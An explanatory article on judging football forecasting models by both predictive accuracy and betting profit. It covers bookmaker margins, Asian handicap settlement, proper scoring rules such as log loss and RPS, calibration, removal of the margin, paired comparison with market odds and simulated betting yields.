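# Predictive accuracy and betting profit as measures of a sports forecasting model

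## How football odds, bookmaker margins and Asian handicap bets work

A sports forecasting model gives a probability for each possible result of a match. An evaluator can score those probabilities against the results, or calculate how much a bettor using them would have won or lost at the bookmakers' odds. The two methods don't always agree. Constantinou (2022), in *Investigating the efficiency of the Asian handicap football betting market*, tested a model on 13 seasons of the English Premier League and found that its accuracy stayed steady while the profit from betting on it varied widely from season to season. A model can also forecast less accurately than the bookmakers and still make a profit.

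To interpret such results, readers need to know what a bet pays and how much a bettor with no forecasting skill would lose. Most of this is simple arithmetic, but Asian handicap bets need more care because the bookmaker often refunds some or all of the stake.

### Odds, implied probability and margin

The traditional football bet is on a home win (1), a draw (X) or an away win (2), so it is called the 1X2 market. Decimal odds are the total paid back per unit staked on a winning bet, including the stake. At odds of 3, a winning £1 bet returns £3, of which £2 is profit.

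Arsenal played Crystal Palace at home on 21 April 2019. The average odds across bookmakers were 1.54 for Arsenal, 4.44 for the draw and 6.03 for Palace. The implied probability of each outcome is one divided by its odds, which gives 64.9% for Arsenal, 22.5% for the draw and 16.6% for Palace. Real probabilities would add up to 100%, but these add up to 104.04%, and the extra 4.04% is the margin.

A bettor who wants to collect exactly £100 whatever the result must stake £64.94 on Arsenal, £22.52 on the draw and £16.58 on Palace, or £104.04 in all. The bookmaker keeps the extra £4.04 as profit. This is 4.04% of the £100 payout, which is the margin, but only 3.9% of the stakes, so the bettor's loss rate is slightly lower than the margin. *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) gives the general rule that the expected payout per unit staked is one divided by the sum of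 the inverse odds.

That rule holds for each separate bet only if the bookmaker takes the same cut from every outcome. On that assumption, dividing the implied probabilities by 1.0404 gives market probabilities of 62.4%, 21.6% and 15.9% (there are other ways to remove the margin). A bettor who takes odds of 1.54 on Arsenal needs them to win 64.9% of the time to break even, but the market probability of an Arsenal win is 62.4%. If the bettor's model correctly puts Arsenal's chances one or two percentage points above the market probability, the bet still loses money on average.

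### How Asian handicap bets settle

An Asian handicap gives one team a head start in goals and offers a bet on each side of the adjusted score. For the Arsenal match, the line was −1, which took one goal off Arsenal's total, and the odds were 1.87 on Arsenal and 1.99 on Palace. Their implied probabilities, 53.5% and 50.3%, give a margin of about 3.7%.

Bookmakers generally pick the line that brings the two sides closest to even. Since lines move in steps of a quarter of a goal, the sides are rarely exactly even, and bookmakers adjust the odds to make up the difference. *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) reports average handicap odds of 1.92 in a sample of 84,230 European matches, with a tenth of the odds below 1.77 and a tenth above 2.08.

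Settlement depends on the type of line:

- On a whole-goal line such as −1, Arsenal's backers win if Arsenal win by two or more. If Arsenal win by exactly one, the bookmaker refunds both sides. (Palace won the match 3–2, so Palace's backers collected 1.99.)
- On a half-goal line no refund is possible. Liverpool stood at −1.5 and odds of 1.91 against Wolves in May 2019, won 2–0, and so beat the line by half a goal.
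- On a quarter-goal line the bookmaker splits the stake equally between the two neighbouring lines. A bet at −0.75 is half a bet at −0.5 and half a bet at −1. If the team wins by one goal, the −0.5 half wins and the −1 half comes back as a refund.

The table covers bets on the favourite at the common lines.

| Line on the favourite | Wins by 2 or more | Wins by 1 | Draw | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
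| 0 | win | win | refund | loss |
| −0.25 | win | win | half loss | loss |
| −0.5 | win | win | loss | loss |
| −0.75 | win | half win | loss | loss |
| −1 | win | refund | loss | loss |
| −1.25 | win | half loss | loss | loss |
| −1.5 | win | loss | loss | loss |

A one-unit bet at odds o returns o for a win, (o + 1)/2 for a half win, 1 for a refund, 0.5 for a half loss and nothing for a loss. For a bet on the underdog, wins and losses are swapped, as are half wins and half losses.

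Both halves of a quarter-goal bet carry the same quoted odds, although an example in the text of Constantinou's paper suggests otherwise. In that example, a bettor puts £10 on an away team with a quarter-goal start at odds of 2, but the odds are about 2.5 for the half on the level line and 1.66 for the half with a half-goal start. A 0–0 draw would then return £5 plus £8.30, or £13.30. At the quoted odds, it returns £5 plus £10, or £15.

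In the bet-by-bet listing at the end of the same paper, returns follow the quoted odds. Liverpool, at −0.75 and 1.85, beat Blackburn 2–1 in October 2010, and the listed return is 1.425, which is half of 1.85 plus half of 1. Manchester United, at −1.25 and 2.01, beat Bolton 1–0 in March 2011, for a return of 0.5. Under its Massachusetts house rules, Bally Bet (2024) likewise divides a stake at −1.75 into two equal bets at −1.5 and −2. After a two-goal win, it pays the first in full and refunds the second.

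The sign of the line is also easy to get wrong in code. The listing gives each line from the home team's side, whichever team the bet is on. For West Brom v Blackpool in January 2011, it shows a line of −0.75 and a bet on Blackpool, which means the bettor had Blackpool at +0.75. West Brom won 3–2, so the bettor got half the stake back.

### Expected profit and break-even probability

For a bet that either wins or loses, the expected profit per unit staked is

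p × o − 1

where p is the probability of winning and o the decimal odds. It is zero when p = 1/o, so the implied probability is also the break-even probability. A value bet is a bet whose expected return is positive if the model's probability is right. A simulation that finds hundreds of value bets has so far found only hundreds of disagreements between the model and the bookmakers.

On a whole-goal line a refund adds nothing and costs nothing, so the expected profit is

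P(win) × (o − 1) − P(lose)

Setting this to zero and rearranging gives P(win) / (P(win) + P(lose)) = 1/o. The implied probability should therefore be compared with the chance of winning given that the bookmaker doesn't refund the bet. Arsenal's implied probability of 53.5% at −1 refers to the chance that they win by at least two goals given that they don't win by exactly one, rather than their overall chance of winning by at least two.

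Quarter-goal lines need the probabilities of particular goal differences. Write A for the probability that the favourite wins by two or more, B for a win by exactly one, D for a draw and L for a defeat. At −0.25 a draw costs half the stake, and the expected profit is

(A + B) × (o − 1) − D/2 − L

At −0.75 a one-goal win earns half the usual profit:

A × (o − 1) + B × (o − 1)/2 − D − L

To get the break-even point at −0.75, set the expression to zero and collect the terms in o. That gives o × (A + B/2) = A + B/2 + D + L. Because the four probabilities add up to one, the right-hand side equals 1 − B/2, and the condition becomes

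(A + B/2) / (1 − B/2) = 1/o

The same steps at −0.25 give (A + B) / (1 − D/2) = 1/o.

All of these are versions of one rule. A bet breaks even on average when the share of the stake expected to win, out of the part not expected to be refunded, equals 1/o, where o is the decimal odds.

Hegarty and Whelan's sample shows why the rule is needed. On lines ending in .25, bets on the stronger team won in full 42% of the time and bets on the weaker team 28%. In the other 29% of matches, bets on the weaker team half won and bets on the stronger team half lost. The stronger team's share is 49.5% when those halves are counted and the refunds left out, although the full wins alone look badly lopsided for a market priced near evens. On lines ending in .75, the stronger team had fewer full wins than the weaker team, 30% against 44%, but its share is again 49.5%. Breaking even at the average odds of 1.92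 requires 52.1%, so on average bets on neither side made money.

#### A worked example

Suppose a model gives Arsenal a 42% chance of beating Palace by two or more goals, 24% of winning by exactly one, 20% of a draw and 14% of defeat. These probabilities are invented, but the 1X2 odds and the odds at −1 are real. The model's probabilities determine the break-even odds for every handicap line.

| Bet on Arsenal | Share of unrefunded money that wins | Break-even odds |
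|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 / 0.80 = 82.5% | 1.21 |
| −0.25 | 0.66 / 0.90 = 73.3% | 1.36 |
| −0.5 (same as a home win) | 66.0% | 1.52 |
| −0.75 | 0.54 / 0.88 = 61.4% | 1.63 |
| −1 | 0.42 / 0.76 = 55.3% | 1.81 |
| −1.25 | 0.42 / 0.88 = 47.7% | 2.10 |
| −1.5 | 42.0% | 2.38 |

The home win at 1.54 has an expected profit of 0.66 × 1.54 − 1, or 1.6% of the stake. For Arsenal −1 at 1.87, the expected profit is 0.42 × 0.87 − 0.34, or 2.5%. Both are value bets under this model, and both lost.

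If Arsenal's winning chance stays at 66% but is split into 38% for wins by two or more goals and 28% for wins by one, the 1X2 forecast and the expected profit on the home win do not change. The bet at −1, however, now has an expected profit of 0.38 × 0.87 − 0.34, a loss of 0.9%. For lines beyond half a goal, a model therefore has to forecast the margin of victory as well as the 1X2 probabilities. Two models with identical 1X2 forecasts can imply opposite bets on the same handicap.

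Settlement errors can easily be larger than the expected profit on a bet. Suppose a bookmaker offers Arsenal −0.75 at 1.70. Under the original distribution, the correct expected profit is 0.42 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.35 − 0.34, or 3.8% of the stake. Code that treats a one-goal win as a full win gives 12.2%. Code that treats it as a refund gives −4.6%, which makes a profitable bet look like a losing one.

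#### Yield

The usual summary of a series of bets is the yield, which is profit divided by total stakes. Many papers, including Constantinou's, call it return on investment. A bettor who stakes one unit on each of 200 bets and gets back 206 units has a profit of 6 units and a yield of 3%.

Constantinou's listing records a refunded bet as a stake of 1 and a return of 1, which adds to the total stake but does not change the profit. Excluding refunded bets would give a higher yield whenever the results were profitable. In the example at −1, the expected yield is 2.5% with refunded stakes counted and 3.3% without them. Either method is defensible, but two yields are comparable only if refunds are counted the same way in both.

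### What random betting loses

A yield means little without a baseline, and the natural one is the yield of a bettor with no model. Someone who picks outcomes at random will, on average, have the same yield as someone who stakes one unit on every outcome of every match. If bookmakers took an equal cut from each outcome, the random bettor would lose an average of 3.9% of the amount staked at the Arsenal odds.

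Hegarty and Whelan checked this on the same 84,230 matches, which cover 22 leagues from 2011/12 to 2021/22. They used average closing odds, the last prices before kick-off. The inverse-odds calculation gives an expected loss of 6.5% on 1X2 bets, but equal stakes on every outcome lost 7.8%. The actual loss was larger than the expected loss in every season. The expected loss fell from 7.5% in the first season to 5.6% in the last, and the actual loss fell from 9.2% to 7.5%.

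The shortfall comes from the favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes lose more per unit staked than bets on favourites. In these data, bets in the lowest tenth by estimated chance of winning lost 17%, and those in the highest tenth lost 2%. The inverse-odds calculation in effect weights each outcome by its probability, so the favourite counts most, whereas a bettor with equal stakes puts as much on the longshot as on the favourite.

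In a made-up match, the three outcomes have chances of 60%, 25% and 15%, and bets on them lose 2%, 8% and 15% on average. The odds would then be about 1.63, 3.68 and 5.67. The calculation gives an expected loss of 5.7% from these odds, while the plain average of the three losses is 8.3%.

Equal stakes on both sides of the handicap market lost 3.6%, less than half the 1X2 figure for the same matches, and Hegarty and Whelan found no sign that longer prices lost more. In *Do Gamblers Understand Complex Bets?* (2023), they showed that losses varied with the type of line. Whole-goal lines lost 3.2%, quarter-goal lines about 3.6% and half-goal lines 4.2%, although average odds were practically the same on all of them, at about 1.92. At those odds, with one unit staked on each side and no refund, the bookmaker takes in 2 units and pays out 1.92, so bettors lose 4%. When the result falls exactly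 on a whole-goal line, the bookmaker refunds every stake and earns nothing.

Hegarty and Whelan also compared different lines on the same matches, because bookmakers may set whole-goal lines on bigger matches, where margins are thin anyway. Across 24,138 matches on which the bookmaker Pinnacle offered several lines at once, bets on the whole-goal line lost 3.0% and bets on the line half a goal further out lost 4.8%.

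The two-way margin therefore overstates a bettor's expected loss when refunds are possible. For Arsenal v Palace, the inverse-odds calculation gives a loss of 3.6% at a handicap of −1. About 28% of matches with a whole-goal line ended in refunds, and allowing for these reduces the expected loss to 2.6%.

These baselines affect how a model's yield should be interpreted. A yield of −3% on a broad spread of 1X2 bets at average odds is still a loss, but it is well above what random picks would have earned. On handicaps, the same yield is close to the result of random picks. The baseline within the 1X2 market also depends on the kind of bet the model selects. A model with no skill could lose just 2% if it backed only the strongest favourites, but might lose 17% if it mostly backed outsiders.

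## Scoring the forecasts and checking their calibration

Yield depends on the odds and on the bets a model selects, whereas accuracy depends only on the forecasts and the results. An evaluator can therefore measure accuracy on every match, including those on which the model would never bet. However, nobody observes the true probability of a home win. Garnica-Caparrós, Memmert and Wunderlich (2022) point out in *Artificial data in sports forecasting* that a result is a single draw from an unknown distribution. A forecast that gave the losing team a 60% chance of winning may have been exactly right, so only an average over many matches can show that a model's forecasts are inaccurate.

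### What the share of correct picks hides

The simplest average is the share of matches in which the model's most likely outcome happened, but it ignores most of the forecast. *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (Constantinou and Fenton, 2012) describes one model that gives a home win 80% and the other two outcomes 10% each, and another that gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. If the home team wins, both models have made one correct pick. But at odds of 1.60, which imply a 62.5% chance, the first model would back the home team and the second would not.

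Draws have little effect on the number of correct picks. A draw is rarely the most likely outcome of a football match, so a model can be badly wrong about draws without getting fewer picks right. Home advantage also makes a poor model look respectable. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) covers 19 Serie A seasons in which home teams won 44.1% of matches, so always picking the home team would have been right that often.

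### Three scores for probabilities

A better measure uses the stated probabilities, but forecasters can improve their expected score on some such measures by misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that a team has a 60% chance of winning, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability q and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). The expected penalty is 0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q, or 0.6 − 0.2q, which is smallest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming that the team is certain to win. If the difference is squared, the expected penalty is 0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q², which is smallest at q = 0.6. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating their real beliefs.

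The three usual scores for football forecasts all have this property. Let p be the forecast probabilities of a home win (H), draw (D) and away win (A), and let y be 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the other two.

Brier score = (p_H − y_H)² + (p_D − y_D)² + (p_A − y_A)²

Log loss = −ln(the probability given to the outcome that happened)

Ranked probability score (RPS) = ½ × [(p_H − y_H)² + (p_H + p_D − y_H − y_D)²]

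The evaluator averages each score over all matches, and lower is better. For a forecast of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the scores are:

| Result | Brier score | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.245 | 0.511 | 0.091 |
| Draw | 0.945 | 1.386 | 0.191 |
| Away win | 1.145 | 1.897 | 0.541 |

The RPS compares the forecast's running totals with the result's. The forecast's totals are 0.60 after the home win and 0.85 after the draw. If the match is drawn, the result's totals are 0 and 1, so the gaps are 0.60 and −0.15, and the RPS, which is half the sum of their squares, is 0.191. After a home win the gaps are −0.40 and −0.15. After an away win the result's totals are both 0, so the gaps are 0.60 and 0.85. The forecast's RPS is therefore nearly three times as high after an away win as after a draw, while its Brier score is only about a fifth higher.

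Because the three probabilities add up to one, the second gap in the RPS is always the same size as the error on the away win. The RPS is thus half the sum of the squared errors on the home and away wins, and

Brier score = 2 × RPS + (p_D − y_D)²

The only real difference between the Brier score and the ranked probability score (RPS) is that the Brier score has a separate term for the draw. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) shows that the RPS reduces to the Brier score in a sport with two outcomes.

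Published scores use different scales. The Brier score above runs from 0 to 2, but *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an introduction to scoring forecasts, uses a scale from 0 for a perfect forecast to −1 for a perfectly wrong one. Some authors calculate log loss in base 2, which makes every figure 1.44 times as large as with natural logarithms. Code for the RPS must add up the errors before squaring them. The formula in Wheatcroft's *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) squares them first, which gives a different score, although the rankings in the paper's text agree with the correct version.

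Log loss is infinite if the model gave zero probability to a result that then happened, so one such forecast makes the whole season's average infinite. Differences in log loss are easy to interpret. If one model's average is 0.02 lower than another's, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual results is about 2% higher.

### Whether the order of outcomes should count

Constantinou and Fenton are largely responsible for the popularity of the ranked probability score (RPS) in football. They argued that home win, draw and away win form an ordered scale. A home team that leads by one goal is one conceded goal away from a draw and two away from defeat. If the home team wins, a scoring rule should therefore penalise probability placed on the draw less than probability placed on the away win. They found nine earlier studies that had used an explicit scoring rule, none of which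 accounted for this order.

Their test used five imaginary matches, each with a result, two competing forecasts and a judgement about which forecast should score better. The RPS matched all five judgements, while the Brier score, the logarithmic scores and the count of correct picks all failed to match the last two. The fourth match in their manuscript is a home win. One model gave probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for a home win, draw and away win, and the other gave 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. Both have a Brier score of 0.26, but the first has an RPS of 0.085 and the second 0.125, where lower is better.

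The fifth match, which Constantinou and Fenton admit is the most controversial, is also a home win. One model gave probabilities of 0.50 for a home win, 0.45 for a draw and 0.05 for an away win, and the other gave 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35. Constantinou and Fenton preferred the first, although it gave the home win a lower probability. They imagined a gambler betting that the home team will not lose. The first model gives that bet a 95% chance of winning, and the second only 65%.

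Wheatcroft rejected the test because one result cannot show which of two forecasts was better. In the first of the five matches, one model gives a home win 100%, the other gives it 90% and the draw 10%, and the home team wins. Constantinou and Fenton said that the first forecast must be best. But if the true chance of a home win is 90%, the second forecast is right, and the first model will eventually rule out a draw that happens. For the gambler in the fifth match, Wheatcroft suggests separately scoring the forecast probability that the home team doesn't lose. The same advice applies to Asian handicaps, since no 1X2 score can distinguish models that differ only on the margin of victory.

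Wheatcroft also argued that a score should depend only on the probability given to the actual result, because a home win tells us almost nothing about whether a draw had been more likely than an away win. Log loss is the only proper score that meets this condition. Under the Brier score, if the home team wins, a forecast of 0.50 for a home win, 0.25 for a draw and 0.25 for an away win beats one of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, even though it gave the home win a lower probability. *Who has the best probabilities?* describes a similar case and says it seems rather unfair.

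Two simulations support the argument. In the first, Wheatcroft took each of the five pairs and drew results from one forecast or the other at random. A perfect forecaster always stated the distribution in use, and an imperfect one always stated the alternative. Wheatcroft measured how often the perfect forecaster got the better result under each score after a given number of matches. Log loss generally did best, and the RPS did clearly worst on the fourth pair, for which Wheatcroft used 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60, 0.15, 0.25.

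Both forecasts give the home win 60%, so a home win is no evidence for either, and log loss and the Brier score are the same for both when it happens. Under the RPS, however, the first forecast scores 0.02 better than the second after every home win or draw, and 0.08 worse after every away win. These differences average out correctly over many matches, but the home wins add noise to the comparison in 60% of them.

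The second simulation took realistic probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches and paired each true distribution with a similar but wrong one. When the two distributions were very close, log loss identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. When they were further apart, log loss generally still did best, but the Brier score and the RPS no longer differed significantly from each other.

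Wheatcroft's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, although both simulations include a perfect forecaster and real comparisons never do. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) stresses that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose each outsider in a set of matches has a 10% chance of winning, and one forecaster always says 2% while another always says 19%. The first has a slightly better expected squared error, since 0.08² is less than 0.09². The second has a much better expected log loss, exceeding a perfect forecaster's by 0.031, compared with 0.084 for the first. This fits a general result in Machete's *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) that the logarithmic score favours errors towards uncertainty over errors towards confidence.

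Log loss is a sensible main score for a betting model, and the RPS is worth reporting alongside it because so many published results use the RPS. Some recent papers already report both. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) calls the RPS standard but also gives log loss, and *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) gives both, along with the Brier score and the share of correct picks. If the scores rank the models differently, the evaluator should first check the draws and the very low probabilities.

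### The base rate and the market as benchmarks

An RPS of 0.20 means little on its own, because some matches are harder to forecast than others. If the true chances are 60%, 25% and 15%, a perfect forecaster has an expected RPS of 0.184. If each outcome has a chance of one in three, the expected RPS rises to 0.222. Lower scores are better, so every model will look more accurate in a league with many mismatches.

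A model should at least beat a forecast that gives every match the same probabilities, based on how often each outcome happens. These frequencies should come from earlier seasons, since nobody could have known those of the test period in advance. In Pitcan's data the frequencies were 44.1%, 26.2% and 29.8%, and using them for every match gives a log loss of about 1.073. A uniform forecast, which gives each outcome one third, scores 1.099. A model that beats the uniform forecast may have learned nothing beyond home advantage.

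The benchmark is the market probability. In Pitcan's test seasons, the base rate had an RPS of 0.232 and closing odds had 0.191. The market therefore improved on a forecast that ignores the teams by only about 0.04, and a gap of 0.004 between two models is a tenth of that improvement.

#### Removing the margin

Before scoring the market, the evaluator has to turn odds into probabilities that add up to one. Proportional removal, the division used for the Arsenal match, assumes that the bookmaker takes an equal cut from every outcome, but the favourite-longshot bias contradicts this. In Hegarty and Whelan's data, the tenth of 1X2 bets with the lowest proportional probabilities had an average probability of 14%. The 17% loss on those bets implies that they won only about 12% of the time.

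The best-known alternative comes from the economist Hyun Song Shin, who modelled a bookmaker facing some bettors who already know the result. Such bettors are most costly when an outsider wins, so the bookmaker shortens the odds on outsiders by more. Write π for an implied probability, Π for the sum of the implied probabilities and z for the share of insiders. Shin's probability is then

p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z) × π²/Π) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

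The evaluator finds z by trial and error. At z = 0 the probabilities add up to √Π, which is more than one, and raising z lowers the total until it reaches one.

The documentation for an R package called *implied*, hosted by the R Project, works through a match with a margin of 6.3%:

| | Home | Draw | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 2.05 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| Implied probability | 48.8% | 31.3% | 26.3% |
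| Proportional | 45.9% | 29.4% | 24.7% |
| Shin (z = 3.2%) | 46.5% | 29.2% | 24.3% |

Removing the bookmaker's margin proportionally cuts every implied probability by 6.0% of its value. Shin's method cuts the probability of a home win by 4.8% and that of an away win by 7.5%. A model that gives the home team a 46.2% chance is therefore above the market's estimate under proportional removal but below it under Shin's method.

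The 3.2% is not good evidence that insiders bet on this match. Whelan (2024) argues that z can be positive even when there are no insiders, and that it probably varies with bookmakers' costs and competition. The formula is still useful as a correction for the favourite-longshot bias.

The method used to remove the bookmaker's margin matters most when the model and the market have similar scores. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, scored several methods on 90,014 football matches and five bookmakers. For Interwetten, log loss was 1.00575 with proportional removal and 1.00477 with Shin's method. A model with a log loss of 1.0052 on the same matches would therefore beat the market under proportional removal but lose to it under Shin's method. For Pinnacle, the two methods differed by only 0.00017.

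Goto and colleagues' method, which lowers each implied probability by the same number of standard errors, scored best at three bookmakers, but it beat the next best method by less than 0.0001. Correcting for the bias mattered more than which correction was used.

Draws are an exception. Goto and colleagues found that the proportional probabilities implied about the right number of draws at all five bookmakers. The usual version of Shin's method implied significantly too few at Bet365, and a newer version implied too few at all five. Goto and colleagues suggest that the favourite-longshot bias is weaker for draws, so a correction that treats a draw like any other outsider lowers its probability too much. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) also found that proportional removal tended to give higher draw probabilities than Shin's method in *La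 Liga* data from 2007/08 to 2016/17.

The choice can also affect research that uses odds for other purposes. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found the differences large enough to produce contradictory conclusions about how uncertain matches were. An evaluator whose model scores close to the market should report the comparison both ways.

Asian handicap odds are also difficult to convert into probabilities when bets can be refunded. The two prices then give only the share of unrefunded money expected to win, and calculating any other probability requires an assumption about refunds. Hegarty and Whelan made such an assumption and obtained handicap probabilities with no favourite-longshot bias.

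#### How hard the market is to beat

The market's forecasts are usually more accurate than those of statistical models. In Pitcan's test, the most recent, the market had a better RPS than a goals model in all seven seasons. Pitcan cites a 2005 comparison by Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, who found that statistical models had difficulty beating bookmakers. Goto and colleagues cite a study of Euro 2008 in which forecasts based on odds did better than those based on FIFA's rankings.

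Timing accounts for part of the gap in accuracy between a model and the closing odds. Closing odds reflect injuries and line-ups announced shortly before kick-off, which a model run the day before cannot include. Comparing that model with odds from the day before as well would show how much of the gap comes from late news.

### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts can score poorly because they are badly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities do not match the observed frequencies. Well-calibrated forecasts can also score poorly if they are not sharp enough to distinguish one match from another. Sharpness is how far the probabilities move from the average frequency towards 0 or 1.

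To check calibration, the evaluator sorts the forecasts of home wins into groups, or bins, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of home wins. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and a calibrated model lies along the diagonal. Here is an invented model that made 1,000 forecasts using only three values:

| Forecast of a home win | Matches | Home wins | Observed frequency |
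|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 78 | 26% |
| 45% | 400 | 176 | 44% |
| 70% | 300 | 186 | 62% |

The model is overconfident. Its weak home teams win more often than it forecasts and its strong ones less often.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency across the bins, weighted by the number of matches in each. Here it is 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 8, or 4.6 percentage points. The ECE ignores the direction of the errors, and chance alone makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 1,000 matches in ten equal bins, such a model would typically have an ECE of three or four points, because the observed frequency in a bin of 100 matches can easily differ from the forecast by that much. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of matches and bins.

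The calibration slope needs no bins. It comes from a logistic regression of the result on the log-odds of the forecast:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the forecast and P the fitted chance of a home win. A calibrated model has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too cautious. For the invented model the slope is about 0.69 and the intercept about −0.10, which turns a forecast of 70% into 62%.

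A single calibration slope can miss an error that affects only part of the probability range. Ebrahim (2026), a master's thesis on logistic regression, compared about 30 formal tests of fit and calibration and concluded that analysts should also look at the calibration plot. Football models also need separate checks for draws and away wins, because a model can be well calibrated on home wins but poorly calibrated on either of the other outcomes.

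#### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score for a single outcome, such as home win or not, divides exactly into three parts when all the forecasts in a bin are equal:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each bin's forecast and its observed frequency. For the invented model it is 0.3 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.08², or 0.0030. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each bin's frequency and the overall frequency of 44%. It is 0.3 × 0.18² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.3 × 0.18², or 0.0194. Uncertainty is 0.44 × 0.56, or 0.2464, and is the same for every forecaster of these matches. The Brier score is therefore 0.0030 − 0.0194 + 0.2464 = 0.2300.

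Someone who gives the home team a 44% chance in every match has an ECE of zero. But their forecasts have no resolution, so their Brier score is 0.2464, worse than the overconfident model's. The forecasts are also useless for betting. They would back every home team priced above 2.27, the break-even odds for a 44% chance, and no other home team, so they would be choosing teams only because the market rated them poorly.

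Sharpness is easy to confuse with resolution, but it depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can increase it by saying 5% or 95% at random. Resolution also depends on the results, and rises only if the forecasts separate matches that turn out differently.

Calibration error is much easier to repair than poor resolution. If the invented model's owner replaced its three forecasts with 26%, 44% and 62%, and the frequencies stayed the same in new matches, the Brier score would fall to 0.2270. Improving resolution requires new information about the teams or better use of existing information. Repairing calibration can matter more to a bettor than the 0.003 change in score suggests, because value bets depend on the stated probabilities.

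### Comparing model and market on the same matches

Most of the variation in a model's score comes from the match results, which move the market's score in the same direction. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 for a home win, draw and away win, and the market gives 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18. If the home team wins, the model's RPS is 0.091 and the market's is 0.113. If the away team wins, they are 0.541 and 0.493. Both scores are about 0.4 higher after an away win than after a home win, while the gap between model and market never exceeds 0.05.

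A paired test uses only the gap. For each match, the evaluator subtracts the market's score from the model's, then averages the differences. The average is the same as the difference between the two overall means, but its uncertainty is much smaller because

variance of the difference = variance of model's score + variance of market's score − 2 × covariance

and the covariance is large when both forecasters do badly on the same upsets.

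In Pitcan's comparison over 2,660 matches, the mean RPS was 0.1972 for the goals model and 0.1905 for the market, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.005. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a difference of 0.0067 ± 0.0072, a range that includes zero. Pairing the scores by match narrows the interval to between 0.0046 and 0.0088. Independent samples would need about twelve times as many matches to give an interval that narrow.

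The evaluator can calculate the interval from the standard error of the differences, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of matches, or use a bootstrap. For the bootstrap, the evaluator randomly draws matches with replacement to make a new sample of the same size, keeping each match's two scores together, and calculates the mean difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the interval.

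Repeated forecasts of one match don't count as separate evidence. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* scores a forecast for every minute of play, so its bootstrap resamples whole matches 10,000 times. The resulting interval also assumes that the evaluator chose the model before looking at the test matches. If the evaluator tries twenty versions and reports the best one, its lead over the market is partly luck, which the interval does not account for.

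Even with pairing, one season of 380 matches is a small sample. If the differences vary as much as they did in Pitcan's test, the interval is about ±0.0056, which is barely narrow enough to detect a gap of 0.0067 and far too wide to rank two models that differ by 0.001.

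## Turning forecasts into simulated bets

A betting simulation combines a model's forecasts with odds, a rule for choosing bets and a rule for setting stakes. Changing the odds or either rule can turn a profit into a loss, even if the forecasts stay the same. The simulation must also use only information the bettor could have had when placing the bet.

### Which odds the bettor gets

Suppose a model correctly gives a home win a 50% chance. If the average odds across bookmakers are 1.95, a bet at those odds loses 2.5% of the stake on average. If the best bookmaker offers 2.05, the same bet makes 2.5%. A simulation that uses maximum odds assumes that the bettor has an account with every bookmaker and always gets the best price.

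In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) measured how much profit can come from prices alone, without a forecasting model. They estimated each outcome's chance from the average odds of up to 32 bookmakers, and bet when the best price was far enough above the average. At closing odds on 479,440 matches from 2005 to 2015, they simulated 56,435 bets with a yield of 3.5%. On 31,074 later matches, using prices from five hours to one hour before kick-off, the yield was 9.9%.

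Timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The matches came from different seasons, and the second simulation could bet at any moment in a four-hour window, which gave it more chances to catch an unusually high price. Random bets at maximum odds, with the same mix of home wins, draws and away wins, lost 3.3% at closing odds but made 0.2% in the earlier window, so a bettor with no skill would have roughly broken even at the earlier prices. The right baseline for a yield at maximum odds is random betting at maximum odds, not the 7.8% loss that Hegarty and Whelan found at average closing odds.

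When Kaunitz and colleagues checked the bookmakers' own websites, about 30% of the odds on their screen had already changed, so some of the best odds were no longer available. They reran the simulation without a random 30% of matches and still found a profit. But the odds that changed are unlikely to be a random sample, because bookmakers have the most reason to change odds that differ from their competitors'.

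They then made 407 practice bets, checking each price first, which yielded 5.5%. Finally, they placed 265 bets with real money, until bookmakers restricted their accounts. They report a yield of 8.5% on these, although a profit of $957.50 on 265 bets of $50 is a yield of only 7.2%.

Closing odds are harder to beat than opening odds because they include later information, as Hubáček and Šír note in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020). An evaluator can use either, as long as the forecast existed while those odds were on offer. This rules out opening odds for a model that needs the confirmed line-ups. A simulation at closing odds assumes that the bettor can place bets in the last moments before kick-off, which Kaunitz and colleagues considered unrealistic.

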